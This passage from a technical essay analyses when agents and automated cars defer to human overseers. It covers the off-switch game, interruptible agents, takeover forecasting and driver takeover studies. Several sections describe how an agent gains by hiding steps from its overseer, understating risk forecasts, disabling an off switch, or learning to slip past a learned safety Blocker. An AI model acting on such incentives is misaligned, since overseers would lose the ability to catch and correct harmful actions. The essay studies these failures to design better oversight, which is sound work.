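| What the agent pays for | Step in view | Step hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per takeover | 8.8 | 10 |
| 3 per harm | 10 | 9.1 |
| 3 per harm, but reviewers find only half of it | 10 | 9.55 |
| 3 per harm, and a quarter of takeovers end the task | 9.0 | 9.1 |

When an overseer prevents harm, the agent now avoids a penalty, so it does better by leaving the step in view, even if reviewers miss half the harm. This can easily fail, as the last row shows. If one takeover in four ends the task, the agent loses an average of 1 by leaving the step in view and 0.9 by hiding it. To make leaving it in view the better choice, the penalty for harm must exceed 3.33, or 6.67 if reviewers find only half the harm.

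A penalty for harm can also lead the agent to ask too many questions. If the agent avoids the penalty whenever the overseer has approved the step, and asking carries no penalty, it gains by asking about everything. A penalty of 0.2 per question corrects this. The agent then gains by asking only when the chance of harm is above 0.2/3, or 6.7%, which is the threshold derived earlier for a 2-minute pause and a 30-minute repair.

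### Why an agent might accept being stopped

An agent has a reason to leave the overseer in charge if its own payoff depends on what she wants and it is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this for a robot considering an action of value U to a human. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot and the human share a payoff, but only the human knows U.

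Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the robot waits for a human who stops exactly the bad actions, the expected value is 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate allows for both good and bad outcomes.

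Now suppose the human presses the switch at random 30% of the time. The takeover probability is the same, but waiting is worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the robot should act at once. The general formula shows why the takeover probability can't separate the two cases. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

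Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. When the robot is inclined to act, a takeover predictor estimates P(C). This term has a minus sign, so a higher chance of being overruled, taken alone, makes waiting less attractive. The reason to wait comes from the slope, which measures how well the human's decisions track the value of the action, and a takeover predictor doesn't estimate the slope.

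If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if the human sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. But too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, so designers can't just add more.

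These results cover a single decision in which asking carries no penalty and the human is the only source of information about U. Even then, private knowledge can change the answer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a human who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and her assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

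| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing which code it has, the human should approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational human's goals does best by sometimes not asking. If the question included the type of code, the human could approve exactly when the code matched the system, and the average would be 2. So when the assistant defers, it has to pass on what it knows. But Garber and colleagues prove that adding a limited communication channel can make the best policy defer less often.

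### Learning from interruptions, or ignoring them

An agent that learns by trial and error may find that interruptions lower its reward. In a paper abstract posted by MIRI, an AI safety research institute (*new paper safely interruptible agents*, 2016), Orseau and Armstrong warn that such an agent may learn to disable the red button its operator uses to interrupt it. They look for algorithms that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and prove that one common method, Q-learning, already meets this condition and that another, Sarsa, is easy to adapt.

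Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of the situation it leads to. Q-learning values that situation as if the agent will take the best available action there, even if an operator then replaces that action with another. Suppose a direct route earns the agent 10 but passes an operator who stops it half the time, leaving it with nothing. A detour that avoids the operator earns 8. Q-learning values the direct route at 10, so the agent takes it. A version of Sarsa that learns from the actions actually carried out values the direct route at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the agent takes the detour.

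Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, confirm that how an agent responds when a supervisor changes its actions depends on its algorithm. Some algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the version of Sarsa that learns from the modified actions tries to disable its off switch.

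This protection fails if the designer responds to each interruption by penalizing the action the agent proposed, because the penalty then becomes part of that action's ordinary reward. An agent that learns nothing from interruptions also can't predict them, so a gate needs a second model that learns from them.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch problem to a task with many steps. At each step the agent chooses to play (act on its own) or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the other three combinations the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati rule out overrides of an agent that plays, to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. Safety then depends on the agent's willingness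 to ask.

Their main theorem states that if switching from ask to play at some step benefits the agent, it can't hurt the human. It rests on two conditions. The game must be a potential game, which means that the two players' values have the form

V_agent = Φ + U_agent and V_human = Φ + U_human,

where Φ is shared, U_agent depends only on the human's policy, and U_human depends only on the agent's. The other condition is that U_human doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The proof is short. When the agent switches to play, U_agent stays the same, so any gain to the agent must come from Φ. The human receives the same gain in Φ and loses nothing in U_human.

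The agent penalized 3 per takeover doesn't meet these conditions. It gains 1.2 by playing at the doubtful step, while the human bears the harm. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers, and satisfy them by giving both players the same reward: a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each question and each act of oversight. This reward has the same structure as the corrected example above, which penalizes harm and questions but not takeovers. Someone must therefore be able to identify unsafe actions, at least during training.

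The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent keeps a private incentive. If each player's reward contains a private part of at most κ per step, a switch to play that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is a loss of up to 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for stepping into lava in the researchers' grid-world test.

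They also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's instructions leave something out. In tests on 30 other scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. So two models can learn to coordinate when they share a reward that records harm. The test doesn't show how real people would respond, or what an agent would learn from a reward based on their reactions.

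### Training for fewer interventions

In some methods for training robots and simulated cars, a person watches and takes control when the machine makes a mistake. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) notes that two such methods, EGPO and PVP, use cost or value functions designed to make human involvement less frequent. This saves the person work, and in a driving simulator it probably also rewards better driving, since the person can see the road. A coding agent can more easily meet the same objective without improving, because the user often relies on the agent's description of its work.

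When human takeovers become less frequent, we can't tell from the number of takeovers alone whether the agent has improved or more harmful proposals are getting past the overseer. Suppose takeovers fall from 15 to 5 per 100 steps, and that 10 of the original 15 prevented harm. If an independent review finds that harmful proposals have fallen from 10 to 3, the agent has improved. If the review still finds 10, at least 5 of them now get past the overseer.

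Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, uses human corrections without rewarding the agent for avoiding them. It trains a score towards −1 for the action the human took and towards +1 for the agent's action if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. When the score for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help. The agent learns by imitating the human and receives no task reward, so a low score brings it no reward. The score falls as the agent's actions come closer to the human's. Compared with a method that asks when the agent is uncertain, AIM improved human takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40%. However, it inherits the human's mistakes because it treats any large difference from the human's action as a reason to ask.

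### Grading the forecaster

One way to encourage honest predictions is to grade them with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected grade by stating its true belief. The Brier score is a common example. If the forecaster states a probability q, it loses (q − y)², where y is 1 if a takeover happens and 0 if not. When the true probability is p, the expected loss is

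p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest at q = p. With a true probability of 30%, for example, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21 and a forecast of 10% has one of 0.25.

The guarantee assumes that the forecast affects neither whether it is graded nor what happens. A gate violates the first assumption. If the agent defers, nobody learns whether the overseer would have stepped in unasked, so there may be nothing to grade. Suppose the gate defers above 6.7% and deferred steps receive no grade. A forecaster that estimates the chance at 5% can expect a loss of 0.0475 if it reports 5%, but can avoid that loss by reporting 7%, so it gains by deferring too often.

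If the designer adds 1 to every grade so that good forecasts earn a positive amount, the distortion reverses, although the same change wouldn't affect an ordinary forecaster. At a true chance of 30%, an honest forecast leads to deferral and earns nothing, while a forecast of 6% leads to action and earns about 0.73 on average.

The other part of the assumption fails when the forecaster can influence the overseer. In the example of the doubtful step, an honest forecast of 40% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the agent hides the step and forecasts 0%, no takeover happens and its loss is zero. The scoring rule therefore rewards the agent for hiding the step, and the agent also avoids 1.2 in takeover penalties.

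### Owners and outsiders

The owner of a system can also gain from false uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model marks them as "uncertain" and sends them into a burdensome review. The paper shows that an owner can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predicted labels accurate, so an audit of accuracy does not detect the change.

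Checking calibration reveals the manipulation. If a model's stated confidence for a group is 55% but its accuracy is 95%, the 40-point gap needs an explanation. In Rabanser and colleagues' method, an auditor measures such gaps on a reference dataset. A cryptographic proof shows that the scores come from the model in use, without revealing the model. The dataset has to include enough cases from the affected group.

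Outsiders can manipulate the decision to defer by altering the input. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images so that a system sent them to the wrong expert. They note that an attacker might do this to send paid queries to a business partner. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when the attack steered images to a deliberately weak expert. The experts' answers stayed the same in this setup, so misrouting alone caused the loss. A more robust training method kept accuracy at 49.8% and 64.8% respectively under the same attacks, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 67.0%.

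*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, studies systems that learn to classify and to defer at the same time. An attack can block a deferral, cause a needless one or change the system's own label. On CIFAR-10, attacks reduced the standard system's accuracy from 82.7% to 27.5%. With robust training, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.0%. On a set of medical images, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points, compared with about seven on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the robust system scored 71.1% on the medical images and the standard one scored 30.8%.

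All of these experts were programs, and the attacks adjusted pixels using the model's own training loss. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about an agent that reads web pages and defers to a person. But they show that a gate's accuracy on ordinary inputs is no evidence of how it behaves when someone is trying to mislead it.

An attacker may also want more deferrals. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) covers classifiers that abstain when they can't guarantee a robust answer. Attackers who tamper with training can trigger abstentions consistently, so the fallback, which may be a human operator, has to be able to handle the full load, and few overseers could. If the number of questions is capped, an attacker can also use them up by triggering needless ones, so that the harmful command that follows goes through without a question.

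### How far the remedies reach

The simplest remedy for an understated probability is to have a separate predictor estimate it instead of the agent, preferably one that, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't read the agent's explanations. The agent then can't lower the estimate just by reporting a different number. It can still choose actions that the predictor misjudges, and it will learn to do so if its reward depends on the predictor's output. In 2018, Saunders and colleagues saw an agent learn to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. A separate predictor also doesn't help if the agent wins the overseer over, since the predictor will correctly forecast that she won't object. If the agent's developer also runs the predictor, the developer will still want few interruptions.

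Designers can remove the agent's direct motive by making its reward independent of both predictions and takeovers. In the example, the agent then earns 10 whether or not the overseer corrects the doubtful step. An indirect motive remains if takeovers sometimes end the task. If one in four does, leaving the step in view still lowers the agent's reward by 1 on average. Training that ignores interruptions, as Q-learning can, addresses this loss. But developers may unknowingly bring the motive back by training several versions of an agent and releasing the one that users interrupt least. This selects for whatever kept interruptions down, including concealment.

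Grading forecasts only on randomly chosen steps fixes the problem of missing grades. After the forecast, a random draw sends, say, 5% of steps to the overseer regardless of the forecast. Only these steps count towards the grade, so the forecaster can no longer choose which steps get graded. These random audits can also help validate a gate.

On the other 95% of steps, the forecast still determines what happens. Suppose the agent that is penalized 3 per takeover makes its own forecasts, and reports 6% at the doubtful step instead of 40%. On average it avoids 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 in takeover penalties. Its expected Brier loss on a graded step rises by 0.34² ≈ 0.116, but only one step in twenty is graded. For honest forecasts to earn the higher expected reward, the designer would have to multiply the Brier loss by almost 200, in a task worth 10. If the reward has no takeover penalty, the agent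 gains nothing by underreporting, and any positive weight on the Brier loss is enough. Random grading therefore works best for a forecaster whose reward does not depend on the agent's success.

It also leaves open what to grade. Learning whether an overseer would step in unasked requires letting the agent proceed and watching what she does, which is too dangerous when the step is deleting a shared branch. Asking her first is safer, but then the grade depends on her answer, and the question may have drawn her attention to a step she would otherwise have missed.

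## Simulator experiments with drivers and learning robots

In a driving simulator, researchers can safely let an automated car head for an obstacle and see whether the driver takes over. But in most simulator studies, the car first issues a takeover request, so models trained on the results predict how people respond when asked. Experiments with learning robots come closer to deferral, because some of them require the robot to choose when to ask for help.

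### Predicting the response to a request

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an early model trained to predict whether a driver will take control, how long this will take and how well the driver will then steer. The 20 participants, aged 18 to 30, sat in front of a 30-inch monitor with a gaming steering wheel. While the simulated car drove itself along a rural highway, they talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles or did arithmetic. About 13 seconds before a hazard, a tone signalled that they should take control by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

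Each participant went through 45 events. In 18 of them the tone announced a real hazard, in 18 it was a false alarm, and in 9 a hazard appeared without a tone. The researchers left out three people because of missing data, so the results come from 17 people and 765 events.

The model uses the driver's questionnaire answers and data from the 10 seconds before each takeover request: the driver's gaze, pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance and current activity, and the car's speed and position. It was 96% accurate at predicting whether the driver took over. It was 93% accurate on takeover time, which the researchers divided into three classes with boundaries at 2.6 and 6.1 seconds, and 83% accurate on takeover quality, which they divided into three classes by how far the car moved sideways.

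The 96% accuracy means little without the base rate, since always predicting the more common outcome might score almost as well. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe the classes as unequal in size but don't report how many events each contained. The model's AUC of 0.96 is more informative. Given one event with a takeover and one without, the model assigns a higher takeover probability to the one with a takeover about 96% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, whatever the base rate.

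The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the events to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. The test set therefore had about 115 events, so 96% accuracy means about five errors. A random split can put events from the same driver in both the training and test sets. Because the inputs include lasting traits such as gender, the network could partly learn to recognise the driver. The researchers also ran a ten-fold cross-validation that kept each driver's events together, but with 17 drivers, each fold tested the model on only one or two people.

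To deal with the unequal classes, they used SMOTE, a method that adds artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. This helps a network learn to recognise rare events, but it distorts the probabilities. Suppose 10% of drivers fail to respond, and balancing raises their share of the training data to 50%. A network trained on these data will then give a typical driver a 50% chance of failing. If π is the true share and q is the network's estimate, the corrected probability p follows from

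p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · π/(1 − π).

An estimate of 80% becomes 31%. The formula is exact if balancing only duplicates real cases, and approximate for SMOTE. Without a correction like this, a gate that compares the estimate with c/L would act on figures that are far too high. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction* that rebalancing can make models more stable, but that its reliability had not yet been tested in automotive research.

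A driver may also respond too late. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained a model on results from a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The 519 data points are average takeover times, each from one experimental condition, and range from 0.69 to 8.7 seconds. The best version of the model used seven variables. The most important were the urgency of the situation, the time available, the driver's age and whether the driver was holding a device. Its root-mean-square error was 0.81 seconds. High urgency lowered the predicted time by almost 1 second, and low urgency raised it by up to 1.5 seconds, so the same driver may be slower when there is more time.

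Average takeover times can hide the slow responses that cause collisions. Suppose drivers need 3 seconds on average to take over and have 5 seconds before a collision. If their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second, about 2% of them will be too late. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about 16% will be. A model that predicts only the average makes the same prediction in both cases. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using their model as a baseline, to be refined with data on the individual driver.

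A newer study, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looks at the seconds after the driver has taken control. In it, 41 drivers sat in the cockpit of a real car, surrounded by a curved screen. Each driver took over 32 times as the car approached roadworks at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds' warning.

Their model simulates a driver who, like a human, misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that approach quickly and acts after a delay. During a takeover, the system finds the settings for these limitations that best reproduce the real driver's last half-second of movement, then uses them to simulate the next 3 seconds. If a driver brakes late, for example, the system assumes a longer delay and may predict a collision that it would not predict for a quicker driver.

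In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the system gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5% of cases and at least 2 seconds' warning in 58.5%. A version without the human limitations did so in 41.5% and 0%. Every takeover in this test ended in a collision, so a system that warned constantly would have scored 100%. The 200 cases were 57.3% of all collisions, which implies about 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers. If the system warned in 89.5% of all collisions and in, say, 30% of the other 963 takeovers, it would give about 312 correct warnings and 289 false ones.

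### Responding is different from stepping in

These models start from a request or a takeover that has already begun, so they mostly don't estimate whether a driver would step in unasked. DeepTake comes closest, because drivers had to notice the hazard without a tone in a fifth of its events. But Pakdamanian and colleagues report a single accuracy for all events, so it isn't clear how well the model predicted the ones without a tone.

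Experiments on takeover requests may discard the data that a takeover predictor needs. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, recorded 513 takeovers by 57 drivers. They excluded 16 because the driver had taken control before the request or had forgotten to press a button. Excluding the early takeovers is reasonable in a study of responses, since a driver who acts before the request has no response time. But those would have been the most useful cases for predicting when drivers take over without being asked.

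Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, compared requested takeovers with self-initiated ones, which they say have received much less attention. Their 104 participants made 304 takeovers, half of each type. Drivers controlled the car more steadily when they chose the moment themselves, with an index of fluctuations in acceleration averaging 0.84 in their first takeover, against 1.45 after a request. But the requested takeovers also involved avoiding an obstacle, so part of the difference may come from the harder situation. The dataset contains only takeovers, so it can't be used to learn how they differ from moments when drivers leave the automation alone.

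Ansar and Farooq also tried to predict reaction times to takeover requests. Their statistical model ranked pairs of drivers correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network achieved 59% on test data. These results are much weaker than DeepTake's, but the studies used different measures and inputs.

A gate needs to know both what the overseer would do unasked and how she would respond to a question. Let h be the probability that the next manoeuvre causes harm unless the driver takes over, and L the size of that harm. Without a request, the driver steps in in time with probability s. After a request, which costs c, she does so with probability r. The request lowers the expected harm from h(1 − s)L to h(1 − r)L, so it is worthwhile when

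h · (r − s) · L > c.

In the following invented cases, h is 20%, L is 100 and c is 2.

| Driver | Steps in unasked (s) | Responds to a request (r) | Benefit of a request | Expected harm without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 85% | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Reading | 10% | 80% | 14 | 18 |
| Asleep | 0% | 5% | 1 | 20 |

The car should send a request only to the driver who is reading. The attentive driver will probably act anyway, and the sleeping driver probably won't respond. A car using a model like DeepTake, which estimates r, can detect that a request to the sleeping driver is useless, and slow down and stop instead. But the model's estimates are similar for the attentive driver and the driver who is reading, so the car can't use them to determine that only the latter needs the request.

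For a coding agent, s can be close to zero even when the user would object, because the agent can delete the shared branches before anyone reacts. A prediction that she would object if she had time is then mainly evidence about h, the chance that the command is harmful. The agent can usually wait for an answer, so r depends more on whether the user reads the question properly than on how fast she is.

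### Learning to block dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate a person's interventions. Their agents learned to play Atari games by trial and error while one of two researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When an agent was about to do something the team had defined as catastrophic, the overseer blocked the action, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty.

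A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the agent for the next 12 to 24 hours. The researchers chose a threshold that they hoped would let it catch every catastrophe, though it would also block some harmless actions. Like a deferral gate, the Blocker had to predict when the human would intervene, but it replaced her instead of calling on her. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related method from Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a program that has learned from human demonstrations.

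The researchers forbade the agent to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and to shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Pong, it even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker failed in Road Runner, in which a coyote chases a bird and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents often learn to die at the right moment so they can repeat the easy first level and collect more points. The Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is probably why the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of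 an agent without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero. Without oversight, it was 0.005.

The agent got around the Blocker without needing to understand it. It tried many actions, and those that got through and earned points became more common. A test on data from early in training would have missed the problem because deaths were rare then. A takeover predictor for an agent that keeps learning therefore needs fresh labels from time to time. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

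Fresh labels become expensive as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues calculate the overseer's time as

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples needed, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. The same calculation applies to rare mistakes by a coding agent. Users may correct its choice of library every day and so produce plenty of training data, but very little of it will concern the deletion of shared branches.

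The games were also easier to oversee than much real work, because the researchers used only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. In other tasks, the decisive mistake may come long before its effects show, so blocking the final action would be too late.

Saunders and colleagues propose saving human time by letting the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar situations and calling her back when it reaches new ones. They add that whatever decides when to call her must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, a demanding condition for later methods.

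### Asking when uncertain

A robot that only copies recorded demonstrations can fail after a small error, because the error leads to situations the demonstrator never encountered. A method called DAgger addresses this by asking an expert for the right action in situations the robot itself reaches. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how later methods differ in who decides when the expert takes over. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the robot and takes control when she sees fit. The robot then learns from her corrections, but she has to pay attention the whole time.

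In "robot-gated" methods, the expert can do other things until the robot requests help. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks on the same demonstrations and requests help when their proposed actions vary by more than a fixed threshold. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation is new or risky, and its designer sets a target rate for these requests.

Networks can agree on a wrong action or disagree among safe ones. Suppose five networks propose steering values of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, all of which would cause a collision with another car. Their variance is only 0.00004, so the robot doesn't request help. On a wide, empty road they might propose −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, all of which are safe, but the variance is 0.02, or 500 times higher.

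Cai and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert would have intervened, but the networks' variance was too low to trigger a request. On a curve that the agent could already handle, it was high enough to trigger one. A fixed threshold can't solve this, because lowering it to catch the turning car would produce more requests on the curve.

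In *UniIntervene++*, a separate learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with the human as a backstop. The paper also describes RLIF, which treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward, giving the robot an incentive to avoid them.

### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is designed to learn directly when the expert would intervene. The expert first watches and corrects the agent during two warm-up drives. AIM uses these corrections to train the score that determines when to ask for help, Q(s, a), for action a in situation s.

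The target is −1 for the expert's action, a_h, and +1 for the agent's action, a_r, if their squared difference exceeds a tolerance ε. The loss is

J_AIM = E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f(a_r, a_h) · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²],

where f is 1 if the difference exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise. Suppose the expert brakes where the agent would accelerate. If the current scores are −0.6 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating, the loss is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65, and training pushes the scores further apart. Once the agent has learned to brake there as well, f becomes 0 and the second term disappears. The agent's action is then close to one with a target of −1, so its score falls.

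These labels exist only for situations in which the expert has acted. To cover others, AIM adds a second loss, which links each situation to the one that follows:

J_TD = E[(Q(s, a) − γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′))²].

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the score with each step back. If γ is 0.9 and the highest score just before a crash is 1, the target is 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. The agent can then ask before it reaches the dangerous situation. Without this second loss, the share of successful test drives fell from 82% to 57%.

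AIM sets its threshold so that 5% of the agent's recorded steps score above it, and updates the threshold during training. After a request, the expert keeps control until her action and the agent's differ by no more than the tolerance. This is partly why the expert supplied 24% of the driving data, even though the threshold selects only 5% of steps.

Cai and colleagues report that AIM makes fewer requests as the agent improves. But its threshold always marks the top 5% of recorded steps, however low their scores are, so requests become rarer only if the agent's new situations score lower than its recorded ones. The score is also not a probability, so a gate can't compare it with c/L until a designer has measured how often an overseer steps in at each score level.

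The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and allowed each method about 2,000 steps of the expert's time.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Expert's time | Steps driven without the expert's attention | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The expert's decision | 2,000 steps | 0 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement among networks | 2,000 steps | 1,600 | 60% |
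| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty and risk | 2,000 steps | 7,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Learned intervention score | 1,900 steps | 5,800 | 82% |

The expert itself succeeded in 84% of drives. With the same amount of the expert's time, the two uncertainty-based methods did no better than the method in which the expert watched every step. AIM's success rate was 41% higher than ThriftyDAgger's in relative terms, consistent with the 40% overall gain Cai and colleagues claim. In a second test, a simulated maze of four rooms, AIM succeeded in 63% of attempts using 400 steps of the expert's time, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42% using 2,000.

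The "expert" in both tests was a neural network, not a human. For the driving test, it had trained for 20 million steps. During the warm-up it intervened whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than the tolerance, the same rule that AIM uses to label its data. The tests therefore show that AIM can learn this rule from a few examples and that asking for help according to it is useful, but not that people follow such a rule. A human supervisor might accept a different but equally safe route, or fail to notice a dangerous one. Cai and colleagues name the lack of human participants as a limitation, along with their assumption that the expert always acts correctly.

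The robot-gated agents also drove thousands of steps while the expert was not watching. If such an agent fails to ask for help in a simulator, the crash does no harm and adds to the training data. A coding agent that learned the same way on a company's real repositories would do damage each time it failed to ask.

### What carries over from a simulator

Simulators allow comparisons that would be dangerous or impossible elsewhere. Sun and colleagues varied the warning time before the same roadworks between 4 and 10 seconds, and let hundreds of takeovers end in collisions. When the expert is a program, researchers can also find out what it would have done at every step, even when the agent didn't ask. Cai and colleagues used this to measure how often the agent's action differed from the expert's when the situation called for hard braking or a sharp turn. Asking a human at every step would take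 far more time, and being asked so often might change the human's answers.

Simulators can't provide realistic base rates, because the researchers decide how often something goes wrong. DeepTake's participants faced 45 events in about an hour. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, about 27% of takeovers ended in a collision. Suppose only 1% do on a certain road. If a model calibrated in the simulator estimates a 50% collision risk for a particular takeover, the estimate for the same takeover on that road should be only about 3%, even if drivers behave identically in both places.

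Drivers may behave differently on the road than in a simulator. Ayoub and colleagues cite evidence that people perceive less risk in a simulator than in a real car. In their own analysis, drivers took over faster in the most realistic simulators, a category that included real cars, than in simpler ones. Participants also know that something is going to happen. Pakdamanian and colleagues told theirs in advance that the system might fail to warn them, and gave them a practice drive. A driver who has used the same assistance system for months without a problem has had no such reminder, and may be looking elsewhere when it fails.

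## What road data show about takeovers

In everyday driving, no experimenter decides when the car will fail, and usually no tone tells the driver to take over. Recordings of everyday driving therefore include drivers who override a working system on their own initiative, which most simulator studies lack. The recordings show how often drivers do this, but it is harder to tell why, because a pedal press looks much the same whether the driver is avoiding a crash or is just impatient.

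### What the car does after a takeover

*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) analysed 739 takeovers by 16 men. Eight drove Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight drove Teslas with Autopilot, both Level 2 systems. For the ten seconds after the system switched off, the researchers measured the car's speed, its strongest acceleration and braking, and how far the driver turned the wheel. A clustering algorithm started with each takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The researchers chose four groups for Super Cruise and five for Autopilot from the resulting tree.

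| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Mean speed at switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: little change in speed or direction | 143 | 324 | 63 mph in both |
| Braking | 52 | 119 | 58 and 52 mph |
| Accelerating | 12 | 42 | 24 and 26 mph |
| Evasive: braking and a sharp turn of the wheel | 7 | 25 | 12 and 18 mph |
| Swerve to the right | none | 14 | 14 mph |

Normal and braking takeovers make up 86% of the total. In roughly 40% to 50% of them, the car reached a slip road or a minor road within a minute. In those cases, it got there about 15 seconds after a braking takeover, while after a normal takeover it took 30 seconds with Super Cruise and 22 with Autopilot. A predictor given the planned route could forecast many of these takeovers without detecting any danger.

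The rarer types mostly happened in slow traffic, close behind another car. Super Cruise had slowed by an average of 11.5 mph before an accelerating takeover, compared with 3.1 mph before a normal one. Yang and colleagues suggest the drivers did not want this braking.

The researchers grouped takeovers by movement and inferred the reasons for them. A gentle takeover can correct a serious mistake early, while hard braking may only mean that the exit is close. The grouping also uses data from the ten seconds after the switch-off, so a predictor could not use the groups as inputs.

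Gershon and colleagues had earlier annotated 428 disengagements of Super Cruise, some initiated by the system, among 14 drivers in the same MIT research programme. According to Schwager and colleagues, Gershon's team sorted the drivers' reasons into strategic, manoeuvre and control. Strategic reasons concern the trip, such as leaving the motorway; manoeuvre reasons concern actions such as overtaking; and control reasons concern keeping the car's speed and position right from moment to moment. The annotators again had to infer the reasons, because nobody had asked the drivers.

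### Plans, preferences and danger

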